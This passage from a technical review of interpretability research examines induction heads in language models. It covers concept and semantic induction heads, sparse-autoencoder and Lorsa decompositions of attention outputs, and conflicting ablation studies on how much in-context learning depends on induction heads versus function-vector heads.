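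Only 5 to 10 heads stood out, and they were largely the same for all 20 pairs of languages and directions. The top heads for language were mostly different from the top heads for translation. About 23% of the heads in the top 5% for one were also in the top 5% for the other (a Jaccard index of 0.13), compared with the 5% expected by chance. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) similarly finds that translation uses many of the same heads whatever the languages, and that the translation-specific heads are in layers 13 and 14 of Llama-3.1-8B.

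Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts before using it, which removes the meaning of any particular sentence. Their translation heads must therefore carry something like the instruction "write an equivalent sentence", which is closer to what an FV head does. Olsson and colleagues' translation head instead attends to the word the model needs to translate next.

### Concept and token subspaces

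A follow-up in Llama-2-7b tested whether the two kinds of head read different information from the same vector. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added together the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads, a set written here as $C$:

$$L_C = \sum_{h \in C} W_{OV}^{h}$$

Multiplying a word's vector by $L_C$ keeps the information that concept heads would normally copy from that word. A second matrix was made in the same way from the top 80 token heads.

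In a classic test of word vectors, Athens − Greece + China should land nearest to Beijing. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time with the model's raw vectors and 80% of the time after they were multiplied by $L_C$. The token matrix worked better for changes of spelling or grammar, such as "code" to "coding". Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but plural verbs worked only with the token matrix, perhaps because a verb's plural form has more to do with agreement than with meaning.

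Each matrix could use all 4,096 dimensions of the vector, but keeping only its 256 strongest directions did not reduce accuracy, so a low-dimensional part of the vector seems to be enough for each kind of arithmetic. The two parts could still overlap, because the experiment compares what each is useful for, not how far their directions differ. The test was also easier than predicting a word from the whole vocabulary, because the nearest word was chosen only from the same task's list.

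### Semantic induction heads

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar name, "semantic induction heads", for a different behaviour. These heads attend to one word and raise the logit of another word related to it. If a text has mentioned a pen used for writing, such a head might attend to "pen" and promote "writing". A concept induction head attending to "pen" would promote "pen" itself, or its translation.

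Ren and colleagues looked at three grammatical relations, such as verb and object, and seven relations between things, such as "part of" and "used for". For each related pair, they considered only cases where both words had already appeared and the head attended to the first more than 2.2 times as strongly as to anything else. They converted the head's output into probabilities over the vocabulary and kept the values for words already in the text. With $p_k$ for the probability of word $k$, $\bar p$ for the average, and $o$ for the related word, the relation index is

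$$q_k = \max(0,\; p_k - \bar p), \qquad \text{relation index} = \frac{q_o}{\sum_k q_k}$$

averaged over positions and pairs. If a head attending to "pen" lifts "writing" 0.03 above the average and lifts other words by a total of 0.07, the index is 0.3.

Scores in InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, came close to 0.3 for subjects and objects. In a baseline that replaced the related word with the tenth token of the text, every head scored below 0.1. For each relation between things, about 5 to 15 heads stood out.

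A head that promoted words near the attended one would beat the baseline without representing grammar, because a verb and its object are usually close together, while the tenth token of the text could be any distance from the verb. A better control would use unrelated words at the same distance. For relations between things, the researchers also replaced each term with a capital letter and removed common function words, which made the input text rather unnatural. Some heads scored well in both directions of a relation, which could mean they respond to a general association between two words.

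Other heads also write something different from what they read. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* describes heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" and help produce the answer "Yuki", in a test where the relevant passage doesn't contain the answer word. Tests for literal copying can miss such heads.

### Should they all be called induction heads?

These heads share a name, but most of them don't share the behaviour that defines an induction head.

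| Head | Where it attends | What it promotes | Result on repeated random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction head | The next token | The same token | Passes |
| Olsson and colleagues' pattern-matching head | The label of a similar example | The same label | Passes |
| Olsson and colleagues' translation head | The next word's counterpart | Its translation, probably with help from later layers | Matches strongly, copies weakly |
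| Concept induction head | The end of the next word | The whole word's meaning | Usually weak |
| Semantic induction head | One word of a related pair | The other word | Not part of the definition |

Feucht and colleagues report prefix-matching scores of up to 0.20 for top concept heads in Llama-2-7b, below the cut-off of 0.3 that several papers use, though some heads with high concept scores may exceed that cut-off. The name "induction head" fits semantic induction heads least well, because their definition doesn't require the current token to match anything earlier, and they don't promote a copy of what they attend to. Yang and colleagues use a similar name, "symbolic induction heads", for heads that continue abstract patterns such as ABA.

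The term "concept induction head" is already being used more loosely. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave six models short texts in which a technician is "he" and a customer is "she", then asked for the technician's pronoun. They called a head a concept induction head if it promoted the technician's pronoun, and a token-copying head if it promoted the customer's. Pronouns are single tokens, so this test can't show whether a head carries a whole multi-token word.

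The two groups behaved differently. Ablating 11 concept heads in OLMo-2-1B cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, but in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating concept heads did no more damage than ablating random heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating one token-copying head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, presumably because that head had been increasing the probability of the wrong pronoun. Trinley and colleagues used only 50 examples for each ablation, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

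Using one term for all these heads would make ablation results hard to interpret. For example, the claim that Llama-2-7b needs induction heads to translate is true of concept heads but not of token heads. A single term would also suggest that the evidence for the two-layer mechanism applies to heads that nobody has shown to use it. And if "induction head" could mean any head that uses earlier text in a meaningful way, the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning would be almost impossible to disprove.

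It is therefore clearer to keep "induction head" for heads that pass the random-token test, and to treat concept induction heads as separate despite their name. A head that passes both tests can have both labels. The drawback is that a search with random tokens will miss most of the heads that copy meaning, and those may be the more important ones to find in a model used for translation.

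## Splitting induction head outputs into features with sparse autoencoders

The scores and labels so far describe whole heads, so they miss detail if one head does several unrelated jobs or several heads share one job. A high prefix-matching score doesn't show whether a head also completes web addresses, and a head with a modest score may still account for half of the heads' combined effect on predicting a particular word.

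Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers study units smaller than an attention head. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on attention head outputs from all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, one layer of Google's Gemma-2B, and the second layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer model with MLPs.

### From head outputs to features

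Kissane and colleagues concatenate each head's attention-weighted average of value vectors across all the heads in a layer. In GPT-2 Small, 12 heads with 64 numbers each give a vector $z$ of 768 numbers. They do this before the layer's output matrix mixes the heads, so it is still clear which numbers came from which head.

They then train an SAE to rewrite $z$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

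$$z = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i \ge 0$ is how strongly the feature is active, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is what the SAE fails to capture. The dictionaries for GPT-2 Small hold 24,576 or 49,152 features, and at most about 20 of them are active at a typical position.

Each direction $d_i$ has the same layout as $z$, so it splits into one slice per head. With $d_{i,k}$ for the slice that belongs to head $k$, that head's share of the feature is

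$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If a layer had three heads and a feature's slices had lengths 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the first head would get a share of 0.75. The calculation uses only the SAE's weights, so it shows how much a head tends to contribute to the feature, not how much it contributes on a particular text.

For a particular text, the researchers trace the activation back to its sources. Write $w_{i,k}$ for the part of the SAE's encoder that reads head $k$, $v_s^k$ for that head's value vector at source position $s$, and $a_s^k$ for the attention it pays there. Leaving out constants,

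$$f_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \sum_s a_s^k\; w_{i,k}^{\top} v_s^k\Big)$$

Each term is the contribution of one earlier token through one head. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution.

### A feature for "board"

All the models they studied had features that represent "this token comes next by induction". They looked most closely at a "board" feature in GELU-2L, which activates when a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again. For example, it activates on "black" if "blackboard" appeared earlier.

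To test how specific the feature is, they wrote a simple rule to flag every case of this pattern and compared its flags with the feature's activations. Strong activations nearly always coincided with flagged cases. Weak ones included false positives, though some of these were looser repeats that the rule had missed.

The reverse test looked for cases the rule flagged but where the feature stayed inactive, and found 68 in a million tokens. The researchers read all of them and found that "board" would clearly have been the wrong prediction, often because a longer repeat pointed to a different token. So these are mostly failures of the rule, though it is hard to calculate a miss rate without knowing how many cases the rule flagged in total.

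On repeated random tokens, the feature was active only where "board" came next, so it does not respond to all induction. It also does not respond every time the model expects "board". It stayed inactive in a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board", but became active when "chalkboard" was added earlier in the sentence.

Head 1.6 (layer 1, head 6, both counted from zero), a known induction head, explained 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. When the feature was strongly active, earlier "board" tokens accounted for over 99.9% of the variance. Ablating the feature increased the loss, and 82% of the total increase came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

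Next, Kissane and colleagues searched the same SAE for similar features. They found 586 others for which head 1.6 had a share of at least 0.6, and checked each against the token it most promotes. A feature passed if, in more than 60% of sampled texts, it stayed inactive before the token's first appearance and became active when the same pair of tokens recurred. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features for which head 1.6 had a small share.

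These hundreds of features could all come from one mechanism. An induction head that copies whatever it attends to writes a different vector for each token, and each SAE feature has only one direction, so the SAE needs many features to represent one general behaviour. Luger and colleagues make this criticism of several methods, and suggest that copying induction may be better understood as a single behaviour. GELU-2L's dictionary has 16,384 features for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it can't have a separate feature for every token.

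### Heads with several jobs

Kissane and colleagues examined what each head in GPT-2 Small does by judging whether the ten features to which it contributed the largest share were related. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so the researchers estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

The top SAE features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. In a check that didn't use SAEs, ablating the head raised the loss on each task more than ablating any other head in its layer.

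The 90% figure could be too low or too high. Ten features per head are a small sample, so a head that seems to have one role may have others. But the figure also includes eight heads as having several roles when only one or two of their ten features were exceptions, and it depends on how broadly one defines a role. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 track what a text is about. The annotator counted the head as having several roles because the subjects were unrelated, but tracking the subject could reasonably count as a single role.

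Two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Luger and colleagues describe, illustrate the difficulty. One clearly has three jobs:

- It attends from the second part of a year to the first, because the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776".
- It links the parts of long words.
- It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width.

In multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, the other head finds content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that these seemingly unrelated behaviours are one general behaviour, although completely different features are active in each task, so counting behaviours by their features could easily have given three.

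### Long and short prefixes

Olsson and colleagues noticed that large models contain many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. Kissane and colleagues propose that some of these heads specialise. They compared the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of head 5.1 were active mainly when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text, as in "A B C … A B", while one matching token was usually enough for those of head 5.5.

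They confirmed the difference in four ways that don't rely on SAEs:

1. On synthetic sequences where only one token matched, head 5.1 had an induction score below 0.3, and head 5.5 scored about 0.7. When two or more tokens matched, head 5.1 rose above 0.7. Head 5.5 rose too, but less sharply.
2. In real text with a longer match, they replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens near the end with a random one, so that only one still matched. The average attention of head 5.1 to the correct token fell from 0.55 to 0.05. Head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.
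3. Head 5.1's direct effect on the correct token's logit also rose sharply with longer matches, while head 5.5's stayed about the same.
4. In a random sample of training text, they looked at places where either head attended strongly to something other than the start token. Head 5.1 was mostly following longer matches, and head 5.5 was mostly following single-token ones.

The second test is the most convincing, because it uses natural text and changes only one token. It also shows how scores on repeated random tokens can mislead, since longer matches are nearly always available there. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* ranks head 5.1 as the strongest induction head in GPT-2 Small, yet this head almost stops doing induction when only one token matches.

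Both kinds of head could be useful. A single-token match is possible as soon as a word recurs, but it predicts the next word poorly after common words like "the" or "of". A two-token match is more reliable but occurs less often.

This is a good explanation of why GPT-2 Small has these two heads, but a weaker explanation of redundancy in general. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* found that both induction heads in a two-layer model are sensitive to longer matches, so models don't always split long and short matches between heads. That split alone also can't explain why Llama-3-8B has about 30 heads with high prefix-matching scores. Heads may also differ in what they match. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely.

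Some of the redundancy may also be real. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trained GPT-2 and OLMo to make their attention sparse. Accounting for 90% of a model's behaviour on a copying task then took substantially fewer heads than in the original models. The originals may therefore use more heads for copying than the task requires. But the extra training could have moved work from one head to another, and a plain copying task wouldn't reveal what a specialised head is for.

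### What the SAEs miss

Kissane and colleagues measure the quality of an SAE by running the model with $\hat z$, the SAE's reconstruction, in place of $z$. They compare the resulting loss with the loss when the layer's attention output is set to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L(\hat z) - L(z)}{L(0) - L(z)}$$

If zeroing the output raised the loss by 0.08 and using the SAE's reconstruction raised it by 0.02, the SAE would recover 75% of the increase caused by zeroing. The SAE for Gemma-2B, the largest model in the study, recovered 75% with about 90 active features per position. The SAE for layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, which contains heads 5.1 and 5.5, recovered 85%. These percentages may overstate the quality of the reconstructions, because replacing the output with its average instead of zero would probably raise the loss less, and the same reconstruction would then recover a smaller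 percentage.

The claim that most features are interpretable is based on judgments by two of the researchers, who rated 30 randomly chosen features per SAE. They could explain 66% of those from Gemma-2B (95% confidence interval: 47% to 83%). They trained the SAEs on sequences of only 128 tokens, so the features may not cover induction over longer distances.

More fundamentally, the method takes the attention weights as given. It can therefore show that head 1.6 copied "board" from an earlier position, but not why the head attended there or how head 5.1 checks for a longer match. Kamath and colleagues' feature-pair method addresses this gap.

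### Decomposing attention itself

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace a whole attention layer with thousands of much simpler heads. They call the method Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. Each small head, or unit, writes in only one direction $o_h$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_h\, o_h, \qquad z_h = \sum_s a_s^h\; v_h^{\top} x_s$$

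Here $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$, $a_s^h$ is the unit's attention to that position, and $v_h$ is the direction the unit reads. Only the $K$ most active units contribute at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace a layer's 12 heads, and 64 are active at once. Unlike an SAE, Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, so researchers can study where each unit attends. Each group of 64 units shares one circuit, so a layer has 96.

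In Pythia-160M, the method found separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations, on Italian text and on the token "ve". Another unit follows the steps of the two-layer mechanism, but only for the word "you". It matches the current token, such as "thank" or "with", with earlier positions where "you" followed the same token, and then promotes "you".

Two of the original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, contribute almost equally to the "you" unit, although He and colleagues scored their overall contributions to induction at 4.00 for head 5.0 and only 0.62 for head 5.7. A head with a low overall score can therefore matter as much as the main induction head for a particular word.

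It is less clear how common such sharing is. He and colleagues report in their main text that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, but in their appendix they give a figure of about half, counting a unit as spread if no single head supplies 90% of it. Both figures cover all kinds of units. The paper also presents induction as an example of a job done mostly by one head, which doesn't fit its own "you" unit.

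Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report preliminary evidence of sharing from an 18-layer Anthropic model. They trained 100,000 features, each of which could use any mixture of the attention patterns in a layer. When they restricted every feature to one head, reaching the same accuracy usually took two to four times as many active features. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often used nearly the same mixture. One would expect this if a fixed group of heads copied many different tokens.

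Induction heads in different layers may also carry some of the same information. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the model's clearest induction heads. It needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same accuracy. However, the SAEs covered every head in both layers, so induction may not be the reason for the reduction.

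Jermyn and colleagues took these results as significant evidence of attention superposition, in which the model spreads its attention features over several heads. Luger and colleagues, from the same company, wrote in 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of this in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. The "you" unit probably wouldn't qualify, because heads 5.0 and 5.7 each behave like an induction head on their own and seem to do the same work in parallel.

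Explaining where heads attend has proved harder. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct attention patterns from pairs of query and key features. In almost every version of the method, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, including features for surnames and for words about direction. But the method couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features, so the dominance of induction features may reflect what the method can capture more than what the heads do.

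*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) instead splits GPT-2 Small's weights into components. In one prompt, head 5.5 attends from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". The components that contributed most to this attention were one in the query for names and one in the key for tokens that follow a name. Editing them removed the induction pattern entirely. This is causal evidence that head 5.5 uses a record of the preceding token, as in the two-layer mechanism, but the match seems broader than an exact token match. A match on names in general can't explain why the head picks the word after "John" rather than the word after the other name, since the prompt comes from a task whose sentences mention two people.

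These newer methods have so far shown little about induction in larger models. He et al. also applied Lorsa to Llama-3.1-8B, but the units they describe there handle arithmetic and topics. They recovered a full induction circuit in a two-layer model, but in the larger models their early attempts to find units that feed into one another's queries or keys failed. Most units in their dictionaries were inactive, as were most features in comparable attention SAEs. One possible reason is that attention outputs occupy relatively few dimensions, which *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) identifies as a challenge for such methods.

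The same group has since extended Lorsa to Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides a tool that combines Lorsa's attention units with features for the MLP layers and lists the feature pairs that make a unit attend to a given position. Researchers could use it to check whether an induction unit in that model gets its key from a previous-token unit.

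## What happens to in-context learning when induction heads are removed

Experiments that ablate induction heads have produced conflicting results on whether models need them. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, while Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot performance depends mainly on other heads.

### Ways to disable a head

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros and lets the rest of the model run as usual. This can remove more than the head's response to the current prompt, because later layers may rely on a constant part of its output. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a set of texts. If one number in the output is 5 on average and 7 on this prompt, zero ablation changes it to 0, while mean ablation changes it to 5 and so removes only the part specific to the prompt.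 The result of mean ablation depends on which texts the researchers average over.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the same head's output on a different input. The replacement is a realistic value, but it carries information about the wrong text, so it can cause errors in later layers as well as remove information they use. None of the main experiments below uses this method. The closest is a check by Yin and Steinhardt, who replaced a head's output with that of a different, randomly chosen head. Their findings held under both this replacement and zero ablation.

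Olsson and colleagues mainly used ablation with frozen attention patterns. They ran the model once and saved every head's attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every head using the saved weights. Later heads still attended to the same positions, but their input there no longer included the ablated head's output.

Freezing the attention patterns affects which heads look important. In the two-layer mechanism, a previous-token head supplies the keys that determine where the induction head attends. If a researcher removes the previous-token head but keeps the saved attention weights, the induction head still attends to the right place, so the previous-token head seems to matter much less than it does. Freezing doesn't change the measured effect of removing an induction head in the last layer, because no later heads use its output.

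Attention knockout leaves the head running but stops it from attending to chosen positions. Researchers set the attention scores for those positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero and scales up the remaining weights so that they still add up to one. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the induction target and 0.1 on each of two other tokens, blocking the target raises the other two weights to 0.5 each, so the head writes much more information from the wrong tokens than it did before.

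| Intervention | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The head's output becomes zero | What does the model lose without this head's output? |
| Mean ablation | The output becomes its average | What does the head's response to this prompt add? |
| Resample ablation | The output comes from another input | Does it matter which input the head responds to? |
| Ablation with frozen patterns | The output becomes zero, but all attention weights stay the same | What does the head contribute apart from directing later heads' attention? |
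| Attention knockout | The head can't attend to certain positions | Does the head matter because it attends to those positions? |

Researchers don't use names for ablation methods consistently. Bajaj and colleagues use "mean ablation" to mean making a head attend equally to the whole sequence, so the head's output still depends on the prompt.

### One head at a time in small models

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models with up to six layers. They removed one head at a time, at many points during training, and measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of this difference from the time they began to form until the end of training.

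The result is especially convincing for these models because they have no MLPs. Only the attention heads can use earlier text to improve predictions, since the other path to the logits depends on the current token alone. But the experiment used frozen attention patterns, so the measured contribution of the induction heads includes effects that also depend on previous-token heads.

Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the context. When an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context helps more, and the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens. A worse model can therefore have a higher token-loss difference.

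Removing induction heads also reduced the token-loss difference in small models with MLPs, but the results were less consistent, and removing one induction head in the six-layer model had the opposite effect. The researchers concluded that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but considered the evidence for models with MLPs only suggestive.

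"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for its six full-scale models. It estimates that the computation needed to test the removal of each head in turn grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, because larger models have more heads and each test takes longer. A model 1,000 times as large would need about 10,000 times as much computation.

### Pruning a 66-billion-parameter model

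Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, started from the tasks instead of the heads. They first estimated which of the 4,608 heads in OPT-66B mattered for 14 language tasks, such as answering science questions, and then checked whether those heads were induction heads. Their importance score for head $h$ is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\,A_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

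where $A_h$ is the head's output and $L$ is the loss on the correct answer. The gradient shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in the output. Multiplying it by the whole output extrapolates to removing the head, so the score is a cheap estimate of the effect of zero ablation. It can be wrong when the effect of a large change differs from that of many small ones.

Bansal and colleagues then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. When they used a single ranking of the heads for all the tasks, average accuracy with five examples fell from 59% to 57% with 60% of the heads removed and to 53% with 70% removed.

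They tracked how much of the model's total prefix-matching score remained during pruning. It fell slowly at first and steeply only after they had removed 40% of the heads, so heads that match prefixes tend to be among the important ones. This link was stronger when importance was measured with examples in the prompt than without them. Copying scores showed no such pattern.

Bansal and colleagues explicitly don't claim a causal link. They removed the least important heads first, which left many of the strongest induction heads in place until late, so they never tested the model without induction heads specifically. Their results also suggest that the tasks don't need all of the model's prefix matching, because the total score for it fell steeply between 40% and 70% pruning while accuracy barely changed.

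### Removing the top 1% and 3% of heads

Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads by mean ablation, first the top 1% of heads by prefix-matching score (about 10 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 in InternLM2-20B) and then the top 3%. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

The main tests use patterns that models are unlikely to have learned in training. In one, the model must label four letters "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, the label is "Foo" for a fruit and an animal, and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. If the model has to label "mango shark", the examples can't include "mango monkey", so it can't find the label by matching the word "mango". A harder version has four categories and four labels.

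The table shows accuracy when the researchers intervened on 3% of heads. The letter test and the two-label test use 10 examples, and the four-label test uses 20. Guessing would give 50% accuracy with two labels and 25% with four.

| Model and task | Intact model | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, alternating letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
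| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, alternating letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 41.3% | 37.4% | 73.1% |

Removing induction heads amounting to 1% of all heads could also reduce accuracy sharply. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on alternating letters fell from 91.3% to 59.7%, while removing random heads instead reduced it to 85.9%.

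The "pattern blocked" column shows the results of attention knockout. In the selected heads, Crosbie and Shutova prevented each token from attending to anything that had followed a similar token. At "grape", for example, these heads couldn't attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. At the colon before the answer, they couldn't attend to any earlier label.

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern usually did nearly as much damage as removing the heads. The main exception was the two-label word test, where blocking did a little over half as much damage as removal. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern did more damage than removing the heads. This may be because a blocked head redirects its attention and writes misleading information, while mean ablation replaces its output with a constant.

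The knockout is good evidence that these heads matter because of where they attend, but weaker evidence that they use the induction rule. Every label follows a colon, so an exact match on the colon points equally to "Foo" and "Bar". Something else, such as a looser match on the whole example, must favour the right label. The knockout would also disable a head that finds labels in an entirely different way.

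Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary classification tasks, measuring how much accuracy improved when the prompt included ten examples instead of none. Removing 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads, chosen from its induction heads, cut this improvement by 63.8% on the task of separating subjective from objective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On the sentiment test SST-2, it cut the improvement by 113%, so the ablated model did worse with ten examples than with none. On hate speech detection, however, removing induction heads didn't do clearly more damage than removing random ones. They didn't try attention knockout on these tasks.

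### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested whether some of this damage comes from heads that also do a different job. A function-vector (FV) head carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". They measured how well each head does this in three steps:

1. They give the model ten-example prompts for one task and average the head's output over them. The words differ between prompts, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.
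2. They corrupt the prompts by shuffling the answers. "Hot" might now be paired with "small" and "big" with "cold", so the examples no longer show the task.
3. They run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace the head's output with the average from the first step, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

With $\tilde p$ for a corrupted prompt, $y$ for the correct answer and $\bar h_t$ for the head's average output on task $t$, the FV score is

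$$\text{FV score} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ \text{head output} = \bar h_t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

averaged over prompts and tasks. If the replacement raises the probability of the right antonym from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt.

In another test, Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top 2% of FV heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model. In most of their 12 models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling, which is good evidence that these outputs represent the task.

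Few heads rank at the top for both induction and FV scores. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for FV did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But in most models, the top FV heads are around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads are similarly high for FV. During training, some FV heads start out as induction heads.

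This overlap makes simple ablations misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the experiment but spared any head in the top 2% for FV, removing the next-ranked induction heads instead. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy now fell about as much as it did with random heads. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two ablations widened with model size.

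The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing FV heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads.

The comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because Yin and Steinhardt choose them for outputs that improve answers on few-shot tasks, but choose induction heads by their attention on random tokens. One would therefore expect FV heads to matter more for few-shot tasks. Using separate tasks to choose the heads and to test the ablations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sparing the top FV heads when ablating induction heads also leaves intact many of the heads most likely to affect few-shot accuracy, including any that do so partly through induction.

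### Models that reuse their layers

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated these ablations on three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The baseline was an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters. The second started with 4 layers and grew to 36 during training by repeatedly copying a block of its own layers, and the copies then trained independently. The third had 28 distinct layers and looped through eight of them twice for each prediction.

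In all three models, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. Yin and Steinhardt had found the same pattern. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the baseline on both measures, even when they kept the top FV heads. How much a model depends on induction heads can therefore vary with how its layers are built as well as with its size.

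In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer network. The grown model also finished training with higher prefix-matching scores than the baseline, so removing the same share of heads may have removed more induction. The looped model's scores were close to the baseline's, so a difference in scores can't easily explain its results.

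Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. In the few-shot tests, Kapl and colleagues ablated heads only from the last token of the prompt onward. The heads could still process the examples normally, so the tests may understate how much the models depend on these heads.

The study also helps explain why the two measures disagree. Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of heads and measured the loss at each position in the text. After the first few tokens, removing FV heads was initially more harmful than removing induction heads, but its effect then stayed roughly level, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position. Removing induction heads eventually became more harmful in the grown and looped models, but in the baseline, removing FV heads remained more harmful.

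The token-loss difference doesn't capture increases in loss that are the same at the 50th and 500th tokens. Suppose that removing FV heads raises the loss by 0.30 at both positions, which leaves the difference unchanged. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.15 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.10, even though the loss rises less at both positions than it does when FV heads are removed. Removing induction heads can therefore have a larger effect on this measure without doing more harm to prediction overall.

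Comparisons between intact models have the same problem. The looped model's loss fell more from early to late tokens than the baseline's did, but it was still higher than the baseline's at the end of the text.

### Why the ablation results disagree

The choice of measure explains much of the apparent conflict between Olsson and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt. Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, they found that induction heads matter more than FV heads, except in the smallest models. But Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, as did Yin and Steinhardt, so the disagreement between those two papers needs another explanation.

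Model size makes that disagreement harder to explain. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and FV heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Induction heads became less important relative to FV heads as models grew. If this trend continued, removing induction heads should have little effect in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, but Crosbie and Shutova found large effects in models of those sizes.

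The two groups also averaged over different texts for mean ablation. Crosbie and Shutova used ordinary English sentences, so their ablation also removes any response a head makes to few-shot prompts in general. Yin and Steinhardt used the task prompts, which would preserve such a response. This difference probably explains little, because Yin and Steinhardt got similar results with zero ablation, which preserves none of a head's output.

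Overlap between the two kinds of head could explain more. Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude FV heads from their ablations, so they may have removed some of the most important ones. If 15% of the top induction heads in Llama-3-8B were also top FV heads, the 3% ablation would remove about five top FV heads. Removing so few heads could have a large effect, but it is hard to know whether it accounts for a fall from 91.3% to 51.5% without repeating the experiment with the top FV heads left intact.

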